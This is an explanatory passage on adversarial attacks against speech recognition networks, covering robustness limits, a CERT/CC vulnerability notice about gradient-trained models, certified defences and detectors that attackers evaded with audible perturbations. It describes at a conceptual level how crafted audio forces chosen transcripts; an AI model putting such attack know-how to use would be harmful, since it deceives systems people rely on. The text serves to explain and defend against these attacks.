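Human listeners could still be much more robust than machines, because the limit also depends on s, the amplitude of the noise. If a recogniser and a listener both make errors on 1% of noisy copies, but the listener's copies have noise with ten times the amplitude, the listener's limit is ten times as large. Learning to cope with much louder noise could therefore help a recogniser more than making fewer errors at the current noise level.

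### A vulnerability notice without a patch

In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notices about security flaws, issued notice VU#425163 about this problem. Such notices often name the version of a program to install, but this one describes "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and covers neural networks trained with gradient descent in general. Its first example is speech recognition, where an attacker who can choose the audio can also choose the transcript. Such attacks take from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

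CERT/CC had not notified any companies, because the flaw isn't specific to one product. The notice shows a severity score of 0, but the fields used to calculate it are blank, so the 0 doesn't mean the flaw is harmless.

The formal description, that an attacker can get any label by changing the input by less than "some arbitrary" amount, is too strong if read literally. A standard network's outputs change continuously with its input, so if one answer scores clearly higher than the others, a small enough change can't alter it. The certificates by Cohen and colleagues prove this for changes of specific sizes. The attacks on speech support a weaker claim, that changes too small for most people to notice often suffice.

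CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection. It also recommended testing the model against known attacks and adding other layers of protection around it, and warned that cleaning the input does not work against an attacker who knows about it. Later results for speech are a little more encouraging. Attackers who knew about the detectors built by Hussain and colleagues still got past them, but evading the best detector required a clearly audible perturbation.
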